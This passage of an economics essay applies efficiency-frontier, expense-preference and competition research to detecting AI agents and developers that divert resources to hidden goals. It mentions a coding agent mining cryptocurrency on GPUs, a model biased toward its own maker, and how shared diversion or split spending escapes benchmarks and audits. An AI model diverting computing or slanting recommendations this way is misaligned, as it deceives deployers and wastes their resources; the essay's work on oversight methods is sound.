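With more firms, a computer finds the best mix. Let *x* be a firm's cost and *y* its output. For firm *k*, the program chooses a weight *λ* for every firm *j*, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, to make *θ* as small as possible while satisfying

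Σ *λ*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *θx*ₖ and Σ *λ*ⱼ*y*ⱼ ≥ *y*ₖ.

The smallest possible *θ* is firm *k*'s efficiency score. If there are several inputs or outputs, the conditions must hold for each one. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 allows unit costs to vary with a firm's size. Without that rule, the analyst could scale B down to two thirds of its size, where it would produce 100 for about 77, and C's score would fall to 0.77.

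Basic DEA treats every gap as inefficiency, even one caused by luck or accounting errors. Berger and Humphrey (1997), in *Efficiency of Financial Institutions*, warn that an error in one frontier firm's figures can change the scores of all the firms compared with it. If B's accounts understate its cost by 10, the correct benchmark for C is 85, and C has wasted 15 rather than 20.

### Allowing for luck

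Stochastic frontier analysis fits a curve to all the firms and splits each one's distance from the curve into inefficiency and noise. Berger and Mester (1997), in *Inside the Black Box*, write a bank's cost *C* as

ln *C* = *f*(*w*, *y*, *z*, *v*) + ln *u* + ln *ε*,

where *w* stands for the prices of inputs, *y* for outputs, *z* for inputs and outputs that the bank cannot quickly change, and *v* for market conditions. The term *u* is inefficiency, and *ε* is luck and measurement error. The estimation has four parts, although software usually does the first three together:

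1. The analyst chooses a formula for *f* and fits it to the costs of all the firms.
2. The part of a firm's cost that *f* does not explain is its residual, which combines ln *u* and ln *ε*.
3. The analyst assumes that noise is as likely to lower costs as to raise them, but that inefficiency can only raise them. If the residuals have a longer tail on the high-cost side, the analyst attributes the asymmetry to inefficiency.
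4. From the estimated spread of each term, the analyst calculates how much of each firm's residual is probably inefficiency.

Suppose a firm's cost is 25% above the frontier, so its residual is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. If noise follows a normal distribution and inefficiency follows the upper half of one, both with a scale of 0.2, the expected inefficiency given this residual is about 0.16. The analyst would estimate that inefficiency raised the firm's costs by about 18% and attribute the rest to bad luck or measurement error.

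The result depends heavily on the third step. Berger and Mester found that the residuals in their data often were not skewed in the direction the method requires. They preferred to average each bank's residuals over six years and treat what persisted as inefficiency, assuming that luck evens out. With this averaging, a steady hidden project counts as inefficiency, but a project that costs 60 in a single year looks the same as one that costs 10 a year.

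Both methods can misjudge firms when quality is not fully measured. Berger and Mester point out that a bank that spends more on better service can look wasteful if the data do not record the service. The opposite error matters more here. A firm that offsets the cost of a hidden goal by cutting unmeasured quality has no extra cost overall, and may look fully efficient. In the notation used earlier, a cost frontier can detect *h*, the cost the hidden goal adds, but it misses any part of *d*, the customer's loss of value, that the output data omit.

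### Typical gaps

Economists have applied these methods to banks more than to most other businesses. Berger and Humphrey surveyed 130 studies of financial institutions in 21 countries. The studies included 188 yearly averages for American banks, with a mean efficiency of 0.79, so the average bank used about 27% more resources than a bank on the frontier would have needed. DEA and similar methods gave a mean of 0.72, compared with 0.84 for methods that allow for noise. Berger and Mester studied almost 6,000 American banks from 1990 to 1995 and found that they wasted 13.2% of their costs on average.

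These figures depend on technical choices. In one study that Berger and Humphrey cite, a more flexible formula for the frontier cut measured inefficiency from 10% of costs to 5%. The choice of method also changes which banks look wasteful. One study found almost no correlation (0.02) between the rankings from DEA and stochastic frontier analysis, and another found correlations of 0.44 to 0.59. An investor looking for the bank with the most unexplained spending might pick a different bank depending on the method.

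Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 studies and puts average efficiency at about 0.8 across many industries and regions. Some results are much lower, such as 0.44 for Indian makers of leather products and 0.35 to 0.41 for China's state-owned commercial banks. But a score of 0.8 in one country does not necessarily mean less waste than 0.7 in another, because the two studies may have used different frontiers.

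Studies of productivity find even larger gaps. Total factor productivity is the output that a plant gets from a given set of inputs. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, writes it as *A* in

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*, *M*),

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *M* materials. He compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. If both pay the same prices for inputs and their unit costs do not depend on size, the less productive plant's unit costs are 92% higher. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, and Syverson cites ratios above 5 in China and India.

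The gaps also last. According to Syverson, 60% to 80% of a producer's productivity lead or lag typically carries over to the next year. At those rates, a gap takes roughly one and a half to three years to halve.

Much of this gap has causes other than slack. Productivity here means the output that measured inputs do not explain, so it also reflects better machines and more skilled workers. A plant with outdated machines has high costs but no spare money to divert. Most of the data also record revenue instead of physical output, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive too.

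Even so, gaps this wide make hidden spending hard to spot. If plants in the same industry routinely differ this much in efficiency, a firm whose costs are 10% above its rivals' will not attract suspicion.

### When the best firm also diverts

All of these measures depend on the best firms being good benchmarks. Suppose the best firm in an industry spends 80 to produce a certain output, and another firm spends 100 to produce the same output. The second firm's measured waste is 20. But if the best firm spends 10 of its 80 on a hidden goal, the output costs only 70 to produce, and the second firm's true waste is 30. The best firm still gets the maximum efficiency score of 1, although it diverts an eighth of its spending.

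If every firm diverts the same amount, the diversion is invisible. Let *m* be the lowest possible cost, *g* the amount that every firm diverts, and *e* any other excess cost. The gap between firm *i* and the best firm, *b*, is

(*m* + *g* + *e*ᵢ) − (*m* + *g* + *e*_b) = *e*ᵢ − *e*_b.

The common diversion, *g*, cancels out, whether it is 1 or 50. Stochastic frontier analysis has the same problem, because a diversion that raises every firm's costs by the same percentage becomes part of the fitted curve and looks like an ordinary cost. Berger and Mester say in a note that analysts generally measure efficiency against the best observed practice because the true minimum cost is unknown. They consider this good enough for most economic questions, such as whether large banks are more efficient than small ones. But measuring how much firms divert requires knowing the true minimum.

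Leibenstein suggested why a whole industry might share some waste. In his model, firms set their costs partly by reference to the industry's average cost in the previous period. Suppose the lowest possible cost is 80, and each firm's cost is 45 plus half of the previous average. If the average starts at 100, it falls to 95, then to 92.5, and settles at 90. Every firm's cost then matches its rivals' costs, and none faces pressure to go lower. A frontier drawn through these firms would give them all a score of 1, although each spends 10 more than it has to. The model assumes that each firm is too small to affect the others, so it leaves out the effect of a lower-cost rival expanding.

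The advisers in Leibenstein's evidence could find this kind of waste because they compared the same factory before and after they reorganized it. Comparing firms with a wider group can also reveal it, but only if some of the added firms do not divert resources in the same way. Berger and Humphrey note that banks look more efficient against a frontier for their own country than they would against a global one.

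### What a frontier for AI models would compare

For AI models, the natural comparison is the cost of completing a task at a given quality. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. A model that costs 2 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per success. A model that costs 3 cents an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at about 3.3 cents per success. The frontier is the lowest cost per success among the available models and a human expert.

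The cost has to include everything the agent uses. The coding agent described in *Let It Flow* mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors, so a measure that counted only tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, would have missed the mining. *Cost-of-Pass* adds charges for outside services to the price of tokens, and a deployer could also add processor time.

*CP-Agent* (2026) applies DEA to methods of solving competitive programming problems with AI, using the average charge per problem as the input and the share of problems solved as the output. In one comparison, every method ran on the same DeepSeek model, and the plain model, an existing method called Reflexion and the paper's own agent were all on the frontier. This form of DEA always gives the cheapest method a perfect score, however few problems it solves. Since all the methods used the same model, any computing that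 the model itself wasted could be part of every method's cost.

A frontier built on prices can also mislead, because prices include profit margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares the price and quality of 318 models and finds only two on the frontier, both very cheap models from the company Liquid. Mean efficiency was 0.087, so the typical model cost 11.5 times as much as its equivalent on the frontier. OpenAI's models averaged 0.12 and Anthropic's 0.04, which the paper attributes to premium pricing. Anthropic's score therefore does not show that it wastes 96% of its spending. A single quality score may also miss some of what these companies' customers pay for.

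Measuring physical inputs avoids the problem of margins. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) compares models by the energy each query uses and by measures of water use and carbon emissions. Standard DEA rates each model using the weights that give it the highest score, so a model that uses a lot of energy but little water can score well if most of the weight is on water. The study therefore uses cross-efficiency, which also rates each model using the weights that are best for the other models. An agent that diverts processor time uses extra electricity, so energy per completed task is a more direct sign of diversion than price.

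None of these choices solves the problem of shared diversion, and AI models have more ways to share a diversion than most firms do. Developers train their models on much of the same public text. They also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is known as distillation. The new model learns to reproduce the older model's answers, which may include habits that neither developer chose. If the older model writes long passages of reasoning that don't improve its answers, the new one may too. A slight preference for one supplier's products could spread the same way. Comparing the two models would then reveal little more than comparing two copies of the same agent. It is unclear how often anything as specific as a hidden goal spreads like this.

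Comparing models from different companies makes it easier to find a goal that benefits only one developer. The bias that Finke and Casper describe protects a model's own maker, so other companies' models can serve as a check on it. Such comparisons work better against a goal that one company planted than against one that many models acquired from shared training material.

The human expert in *Cost-of-Pass* is a partly independent benchmark, but often an expensive one. If an expert costs $20 per task and every model costs 30 cents, all the models could waste half their computing and still look cheap. A deployer can learn more by comparing an agent with itself, as Leibenstein's advisers did with factories. For example, the deployer could cut the allowance for a routine job from 100 processor-hours to 90 and check the results. If the work is just as good, at least 10 of the original hours were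 unnecessary, whatever other agents use. If the work gets worse, the agent may have needed all 100 hours, or it may have kept a hidden project going and cut back on the job.

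## Expense preference: measuring what managers spend on their own aims

A cost frontier can show that a firm spends more than it needs to, but not what the extra money is for. Economists who study expense preference start from a guess about what managers want, such as a larger staff, and check whether firms spend more on it when managers have more freedom. Oliver Williamson gave this idea its standard form in 1963. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he recalls that he took up the older question of whether the people who control a modern corporation will run it in its stockholders' interests.

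### Williamson's model

In the model, a manager gets satisfaction, or utility, from three things: spending on staff (*S*), because a large department brings status and security; spending on perquisites such as cars and expensive offices (*M*); and discretionary profit (*D*), which the manager can invest as they like.

The owners do not let the manager keep everything. As Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains, shareholders and the financial market require a minimum profit, and a manager who fails to deliver it may lose the job. Call this minimum *π*₀. If the firm sells *x* units, its revenue *R* depends on both *x* and *S*, since staff help to sell the product, and its production cost is *C*. Leaving out taxes, discretionary profit is

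*D* = *R*(*x*, *S*) − *C*(*x*) − *S* − *M* − *π*₀.

The manager chooses *x*, *S* and *M* to maximize *U*(*S*, *M*, *D*), and *D* cannot be negative. Let *U*_S be the utility of one more dollar of staff spending, and define *U*_M and *U*_D in the same way. The best choice then satisfies three first-order conditions:

- Output: ∂*R*/∂*x* = d*C*/d*x*
- Staff: ∂*R*/∂*S* = 1 − *U*_S/*U*_D
- Perquisites: *U*_M = *U*_D

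Williamson's manager chooses output as a profit-maximizing firm would, selling until the last unit brings in only what it costs to make. A profit-maximizing firm stops hiring when the last dollar spent on staff brings in a dollar of revenue, but Williamson's manager keeps hiring past that point because the dollar also buys status. If *U*_S/*U*_D is 0.2, hiring stops only when the last dollar brings in 80 cents. The manager also takes perquisites until another dollar of them is worth no more than a dollar of discretionary profit. A tax on profit strengthens the incentive to spend on both staff and perquisites, since each dollar spent on them then reduces after-tax profit by less than a dollar.

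For a numerical case, suppose that revenue after production costs is 24 + 8√*S*, and that the manager's utility is ln *S* + ln *M* + ln *D*. Profit before perquisites is highest, at 40, when the firm spends 16 on staff. The manager's choice depends on how much profit the owners demand:

| Minimum profit | Staff | Perquisites | Discretionary profit | Profit before perquisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
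| 12 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 29 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 39 |
| 40 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

When the owners demand only 12, the manager overspends on staff by 20. This reduces profit by 4, because the additional staff bring in 16 of revenue. An analyst who counted all 20 as lost profit would overstate the loss fivefold. The perquisites reduce profit by their full cost of 12.

If the owners raise the minimum profit they demand from 12 to 29, the manager cuts staff to 25 and perquisites to 5. Competition that reduced the firm's revenue by 17 would have the same effect with the minimum still at 12. This models the argument that competition limits hidden goals. When the firm can only just earn the minimum, the manager has to run it as a profit maximizer would.

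A ceiling on profit has the opposite effect. In *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980) studied utility companies whose regulators limit their returns. Suppose the owners in the example demand 12, but a regulator forbids the firm to report more than 18. The manager can no longer keep much discretionary profit, so staff spending rises from 36 to about 42 and perquisites from 12 to about 16. Czamanski and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can detect all waste can safely push profits down to the competitive level, but that pushing profits too low is counterproductive if some waste escapes detection. A cap on what an AI developer may pay its investors could similarly lead its managers to spend more on their own aims.

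### How the model became a test in banking

Nobody can observe a manager's utility function, so economists compared staff spending at firms whose managers had different amounts of freedom. American banks in the 1960s and 1970s suited this comparison well because many of them did similar work under different degrees of competition. *Regulation, deregulation and managerial behaviour* (Gropper and Oswald, 1996) explains that the law fixed key interest rates and restricted entry, some local markets had only one bank or a few, and owners often did not run the larger banks themselves.

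The usual test follows from the staff condition. A manager for whom *U*_S/*U*_D is 0.2 acts as if a dollar of staff cost 80 cents. Suppose a bank's output depends equally on labour and capital, in the standard formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas. If its manager treats labour as 20% cheaper than it is, the bank hires 1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12 times as many workers for the same output. The excess is 12% whether the bank is large or small and whether local wages are high or low. The analyst can therefore estimate

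ln *L* = *a* + *b* ln *q* + *g* ln *w* + *kP*,

where *L* is the number of workers, *q* output and *w* the wage, and *P* is 1 for banks that face little competition and 0 for the rest. A positive *k* suggests expense preference, and in this example *k* would be about 0.11. Economists call this an intercept test, because *k* raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

Edwards (1977), in *Managerial Objectives in Regulated Industries*, applied the idea to combined figures for the banks in each of 44 metropolitan areas. He compared areas where a few banks held more than a critical share of the market with the rest. Banks spent more on wages and salaries where they had more monopoly power. They also charged higher prices in the monopolistic areas, but their reported profits were not correspondingly higher, as would happen if managers had spent the difference. The same pattern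 could also arise if managers used their market power to avoid effort, or if workers bargained for a share of the profits.

Area totals cannot show whether the banks that overspent were the ones whose owners had little control. Hannan and Mavinga (1980), in *Expense Preference and Managerial Control*, therefore used data on individual banks, including how widely their shares were spread among owners. An owner who runs a bank pays for unnecessary staff with their own money, but a hired manager does not. The study covered spending on furniture, equipment and premises as well as salaries at 366 Pennsylvania banks in 1970. Manager-controlled banks in less competitive markets spent more than owner-controlled banks in similar markets. This design is better than Edwards's because local conditions that affect both kinds of bank cannot explain the difference between them.

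### The critics and what survives

Smirlock and Marshall (1983), in *Monopoly Power and Expense-Preference Behavior*, objected to the theory as well as the evidence. A monopoly's shareholders lose a dollar of profit for every dollar the managers waste, just as a competitive bank's shareholders do. Market power should therefore lead to expense preference only if it makes managers harder to control, which Smirlock and Marshall doubted. In the numerical case, a monopoly's owners could demand 40 and leave the manager nothing to spend.

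This objection matters beyond banking because it implies that strict owners can restrain managers as competition does. But the owners have to know that the firm could earn 40. If they judge it by the 12 that similar firms earn, they may be satisfied with 12. Czamanski and colleagues note that much of the information owners would need comes from managers, who have strong reasons to withhold it.

Smirlock and Marshall also objected that larger firms are harder to monitor, so a link between market power and staff could be due to size. When they allowed for size, the evidence favoured profit maximization. But they had only 97 banks, which they divided into four size groups, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

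Mester (1989), in *Testing for Expense Preference Behavior*, questioned the intercept test. She studied savings and loan associations, some owned by their depositors (mutuals) and some by shareholders (stock associations). Earlier studies had mostly concluded that managers of mutuals, who answer to no shareholders, showed expense preference. Mester derived the conditions that the associations' costs must meet for the test to be valid, and found that the data did not satisfy them. Mutual and stock associations had different cost structures, and neither fitted the Cobb–Douglas formula. A positive *k* could therefore reflect a different way of doing business rather than expense preference. Her more general test did not support the earlier conclusions.

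Izawa and Tsutsui (1998) pointed out in *Managerial objectives in Japanese banking* that the usual tests also assume a linear utility function, which makes the ratio *U*_S/*U*_D the same however much slack the manager has. In the numerical case, the ratio instead falls from one third when the owners demand 12 to one fifth when they demand 29.

Gropper and Oswald list ten tests on banks and savings associations, of which six found expense preference and four did not. Their own study compared banks before and after the deregulation of the early 1980s, which exposed banks to more competition. Banks of the same size, with a similar mix of loans and deposits, had 2.6% to 3.2% fewer employees in 1985–86 than in 1979–80, a difference of four or five people at an average bank. Spending on personnel fell too, but spending on furniture and equipment showed no clear decline. The comparison cannot separate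 the effect of deregulation from that of other changes over those years, such as cash machines and better computers, which would also have reduced the need for staff.

Gropper and Hudson (2003), in *A note on savings and loan ownership structure and expense preference*, looked for expense preference in lending and deposits rather than in staff. A manager whose pay or status depends on size may run an efficient business that is too large. Managers who enjoy having staff also see part of the wage bill as spending on themselves, so high wages should do less to discourage them from expanding. In 1979–80, higher local wages went with less lending, but the relationship was about 40% weaker at mutuals than at stock associations. By 1987–88, that difference had disappeared for lending, and a similar difference for deposits had shrunk by about four fifths. They say they cannot be sure of the cause.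 Competition had increased, but new rules had also made it easier for mutuals to convert to stock ownership, so the mutuals in the two periods differed in more than the competition they faced.

The banking studies give some support to the claim that managers hire more people when competition and owners are both weak, but they don't reliably measure how much managers spent on themselves. The fall of about 3% after deregulation is only a change, so it leaves out whatever managers were still spending afterwards.

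### Corporate jets and undetected fraud

Perks are easier than staff to link to a manager's own wishes. David Yermack's *Flights of Fancy* (2006) examined chief executives' personal use of company planes at 237 large American companies from 1993 to 2002. Shares in companies that disclosed such use trailed market benchmarks by more than 4% a year. Share prices fell by an average of 1.1% when companies first disclosed it. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $110 million, far more than the flights could have cost.

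Investors may have taken the flights as a sign that the company was also careless with larger sums. If so, perquisites are useful evidence about hidden spending. But the study does not show that personal flights cause poor results, since a chief executive who takes them may also be worse at the job. Yermack also found that executives used the planes more if they belonged to golf clubs far from headquarters, a clue to what they wanted that was not in the companies' accounts.

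Some perquisites are part of the manager's pay. Upton's *Expense Preference* gives the example of an employer that heats an office. Suppose the heating costs $500, raises productivity by $300 and is worth $250 to the employee, who accepts that much less in salary. The employer gains $50. An analyst who saw only the heating bill might think the employee was wasting money.

Companies disclosed the flights, at least when their value was high enough that the rules required it. Misconduct that companies try to conceal is harder to count. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) uses the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so existing frauds were more likely to be discovered. If these clients had been no more dishonest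 than other companies, any additional frauds found among them are ones that ordinary scrutiny would have missed. For example, if the closer scrutiny exposed fraud at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1 in 100 other companies, then ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, since even the closer scrutiny may have missed some.

The study also found a third. It estimates that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Hidden goals may be even harder to detect, because auditors know what fraud looks like and have a duty to consider it, but they have no such duty towards a legal project that managers have kept quiet about.

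A firm that deploys AI agents could copy this design by reviewing a random sample of jobs much more closely. If ordinary checks find misuse in 1 job per 1,000 and the closer review finds it in 5 per 1,000, ordinary checks catch at most a fifth of the misuse.

### Testing for an aim that nobody has guessed

Expense preference tests can detect only the aims that researchers thought to look for. Edwards looked at staff spending because Williamson's model included it. If bank managers had instead been using the advertising budget to pay for a political campaign, neither his study nor Hannan and Mavinga's would have detected it. A manager can also hide spending by spreading it across accounts. If a project costs 12 and the manager divides it equally among ten accounts of 100 each, every account is only 1.2% too high, which is easily mistaken for normal variation.

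An analyst using a cost frontier could detect the total of 12 but would count it as waste, so combining the two methods helps only if the analyst's list of possible aims includes the right one. The same kind of model also covers aims that are not purchases, such as an employer's taste for discrimination, but the analyst must then examine whom the firm hires rather than its expense accounts.

For an AI developer, a few kinds of spending are plausible candidates:

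| Spending | Possible sign of a preference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | It grows when funding is easy, without better models or more sales | Failed experiments, or capacity bought early |
| Staff | More employees for the same work than at developers with less money | Hiring ahead of growth |
| Free services | They expand even where few users ever pay | Attracting customers or collecting data |
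| Research with no product | It survives budget cuts that end other projects | Research that takes many years |

The banking tests compared dozens of local markets or hundreds of banks, but there are only a few leading AI developers. An outsider can track one developer as its funding changes, but new funding usually coincides with new products and new rivals, so its effect is hard to isolate. Published accounts help little because they do not divide computing among projects. An investor with access to the internal accounts could do better, particularly if the developer records computing by project and employees cannot easily change the project labels.

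Free services call for the output version of the test. A developer that wanted its model to influence as many people as possible might give away far more use than would ever pay for itself, while still running its servers efficiently and keeping a low cost per answer. The test should therefore check whether the last million free users bring in enough later revenue or useful data to cover what they cost. The developer can estimate this for its own users, but competitors and customers usually cannot.

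Research with no product is the hardest of these to judge. Williamson later came to think that a company's internal structure could check its managers. In a company with separate divisions, head office can compare their results and move money to those that use it best, much as a capital market would. But a research group that will have no product for five years has no sales or profit to compare, so head office has to rely largely on the researchers' own account of their work.

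An AI agent has no salary or office, so the deployer has to guess what else it might spend resources on, such as storage, connections to outside machines, or additional copies of itself. But the deployer can run an experiment that the economists who studied banks could not. It could take 1,000 similar jobs and randomly allow 85 processor-hours for half of them and 120 for the rest. In Williamson's model, an agent with an aim of its own spends more on that aim when it has more slack. If connections to outside machines rise with the allowance and the work gets no better, the deployer has reason to investigate those connections.

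The result depends on what the deployer records. With a log of only total processor time, the coding agent's cryptocurrency mining might have looked like a long calculation. Also listing each program and outside connection would have given the deployer a better chance of finding the mining, even if nobody had anticipated it. Neither log would show bias in an agent's recommendations.

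## Whether competition makes managers pursue profit

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Economists now use the term "quiet life hypothesis" for the idea that managers who face little competition avoid hard work and unpleasant decisions, so their firms' costs rise. The idea is much older. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) quotes Adam Smith calling monopoly "a great enemy to good management".

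Williamson's model seems to support the hypothesis, because a manager with less profit above the minimum has less to spend. But the model holds the owners' demands and the manager's rewards fixed, and competition can change both. Economists who allowed for this found that competition can either reduce or increase slack.

### What the models predict

*The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) assumes that firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, and that some firms maximize profit while others have managers with aims of their own. When costs fall, the profit-maximizing firms expand and prices drop, so the other managers cannot keep the whole saving for themselves.

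For example, a manager who has to deliver a profit of 10 and sells 100 units at a price of 1.00 can waste 10 if the lowest possible total cost is 80. If cheaper chips reduce that cost to 70, the manager can waste 20 at the old price, but only 12 if rivals expand and push the price down to 0.92.

Hart's assumption about costs fits AI developers fairly well, since cheaper chips and better algorithms usually reach several of them at about the same time. His result also requires rivals to pass their savings on to customers. If every leading developer spent its savings on private aims, the price would stay at 1.00 and each could waste 20.

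The same thing can happen to an AI agent's computing allowance. If a new software library cuts a job from 85 processor-hours to 60, an agent with an allowance of 100 has 40 hours to spare instead of 15. If a rival agent then offers to do the job in 70 hours and the deployer cuts the allowance to match, the first agent has only 10 hours to spare.

Managers in Hart's model gain nothing from income above a certain level, so they work just hard enough to reach the profit target. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed instead that managers always value more income, so their effort depends on how well the owners reward it. Under this assumption, he found that competition can make the incentive problem worse. He concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives.

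In *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, Schmidt (1997) identified two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. Competition makes a badly run firm more likely to close, so managers work harder to save their jobs. But it also lowers profits, which can make hard work less valuable to the owners and leave them less willing to pay for it.

To see how these effects combine, consider a manager who can try to cut costs. Hard work raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, but the manager dislikes it as much as losing 4 in pay. If the attempt fails, the firm closes with probability *r*, and losing the job would cost the manager 10. The owners can offer a bonus *b* for success. It is just large enough when

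0.5 × (*b* + 10*r*) = 4.

| Competition | Chance of closure after failure | Value of success to owners | Bonus needed | Average cost of bonus | Average gain from hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Moderate | 40% | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Intense | 50% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The owners gain from offering the bonus only when competition is moderate. A monopoly's owners would have to pay too much, because their manager doesn't fear closure. Under intense competition the bonus is cheap, but a successful cost cut is worth even less. Schmidt gives a similar example, in which the manager's effort rises as competitors enter a monopolized market and falls once competition becomes too intense.

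A similar calculation applies to supervising AI agents. A company that makes a $5 profit on each job its AI agent does can afford to pay someone $1 to check the agent's logs. If competition reduces that profit to 50 cents a job, the company can no longer afford the check, even if its agents waste more than before.

Michael Raith's *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives* (2003) models a market that firms can enter and leave. If customers become more willing to switch firms, profits fall and some firms leave. The remaining firms sell more, so each gains more from reducing its unit costs and has reason to offer its managers stronger incentives to do so. A saving of one cent a unit is worth $1 million to a firm that sells 100 million units and $1.5 million to one that sells 150 million. If competition increases because entry becomes cheaper, more firms share the market, each sells less,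 and incentives weaken. Managers at AI developers would therefore face stronger incentives if customers became more willing to switch developers, but weaker ones if many small developers entered the market, though people might describe both changes as stronger competition.

Competition also changes what owners can learn from a firm's results. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell, 2001) uses a numerical example to show that a monopoly can waste a lot because its owners cannot compare their top managers with those of rival firms. But *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) shows that competition can make it harder to infer from a firm's output what its manager did. Investors who see only a developer's results may be unable to tell whether it had a poor quarter because a rival released a better model, because its own research failed,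 or because its managers diverted resources.

### Evidence from product markets

Stephen Nickell's *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996) examined about 670 British manufacturing companies. Productivity grew faster at companies with more competitors or smaller rents. It grew nearly 4 percentage points a year faster at a company with rents at the 20th percentile than at one with rents at the 80th. Giroud and Mueller point out that managers' slack may not explain this, because a company with more competitors also has more successes and failures to learn from.

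Allen Berger and Timothy Hannan tested the hypothesis on American banks of the 1980s in *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry* (1998). Banks in more concentrated markets were less cost-efficient, and the resulting loss was several times larger than the loss from monopoly pricing as economists usually calculate it. Efficient banks can also make their markets more concentrated by winning customers, but this would have hidden the pattern rather than created it. Other differences between local markets could still explain part of the result.

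A sudden change in competition is more informative. James Schmitz (2005) studied iron ore mines in the United States and Canada. For almost a century, producers around the Great Lakes had faced no foreign competition in the region's steel market. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at well below the local price. Output per worker at the American and Canadian mines had changed little in the previous decade, but within a few years it doubled, and output per unit of materials rose by more than half.

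Most of the gain came from changes in work practices, which reduced overstaffing and kept equipment running more of the time. The mines could apparently have made many of these changes earlier, so they had a great deal of slack. But much of this slack consisted of rules about who did which job, rather than managers spending money on their own projects.

Competition can also raise an industry's average productivity without changing any single firm, if the worst firms close or lose sales. In *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020), Matthew Backus tried to separate these explanations by studying American makers of ready-mix concrete, which hardens too quickly to travel far and so is sold in many separate local markets. He found that the plants themselves were more productive in more competitive markets. He found no evidence that weak plants closed more often in those markets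 or that more sales shifted to strong ones. This supports the view that competition changes how people run a business, although plants may also have improved by specializing.

### Takeover protection

Managers who waste money risk a hostile takeover, in which a buyer gains control of the company against their wishes. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws, which made such takeovers harder. Under these laws, a buyer whose stake passed a set threshold had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often needed those assets to repay what they had borrowed for the purchase.

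Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) to see what managers do when the threat weakens. They compared factories owned by companies in states that had passed a law with factories owned by other companies. After a law passed, workers' wages rose, while productivity and profitability fell. Companies also closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions rather than to build larger companies.

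Giroud and Mueller asked whether the laws had the same effect in competitive industries. Their data covered 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995. A company is subject to the law of the state where it is incorporated, and only 38% of the companies were incorporated in the state where they were located. The researchers could therefore control for conditions in each company's industry and home state.

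They measured competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 0.10 for an industry of ten equal firms and 0.50 for an industry of two. On average, the laws reduced companies' return on assets (operating income divided by total assets) by 0.6 percentage points from about 7.4%. The fall was about 0.33 percentage points larger for every 0.1 increase in the index. Share prices followed a similar pattern when newspapers first reported that a law was coming.

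| Concentration of industry | Change in return on assets | Change in share price at first news |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | Not significant | Not significant |
| Middle third | −0.8 points | −0.44% |
| Highest third | −1.2 points | −0.67% |

Giroud and Mueller also found that wages, overheads and the cost of inputs rose after the laws, but only in less competitive industries. Managers there seem to have bargained less hard with suppliers, unions and their own departments. The researchers checked whether companies had merely stopped exaggerating their profits once they had less fear of takeover, and found no change in the accounting adjustments that companies typically use to do this.

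The study measured how much profits changed, not how much slack existed to begin with. Giroud and Mueller think it quite plausible that every industry has some minimum level of slack. So managers in even the most competitive industries they studied may have some money to spend on a hidden goal.

### Objections to the takeover studies

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that many studies of these laws misjudge how well protected companies were. Their 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, gives the example of Massachusetts, which passed its business combination law in July 1989. The usual method treats the state's companies as unprotected before then, even though an earlier law had given them very strong protection from May 1976 until June 1982, when the Supreme Court struck down a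 similar law. Another 37 states had also passed laws like the earlier one.

Other takeover protections overlapped with the business combination laws. Many companies could use a poison pill, which lets shareholders buy new shares cheaply when an outsider's stake passes a limit, making a takeover very expensive. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws. When the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy shares in Boeing in July 1987, Washington State passed a law within two weeks. Researchers cannot learn how protection affects companies in general from a law that a company requested because it was in trouble.

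Karpoff and Wittry repeated the test of average return on assets. With the usual method, they estimated that business combination laws reduced it by 1.7 points. When they accounted for the other laws, court decisions and companies' lobbying, the effect became smaller and statistically insignificant. Other protections, including laws that secured companies' right to use poison pills, were still associated with lower returns. Among companies that already had their own takeover defences, business combination laws had no significant effect on any of the seven outcomes they examined.

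They also simulated data in which the earlier laws had an effect but business combination laws had none. The usual method gave false positives for business combination laws in 52% of the simulations, when the expected rate was about 10%.

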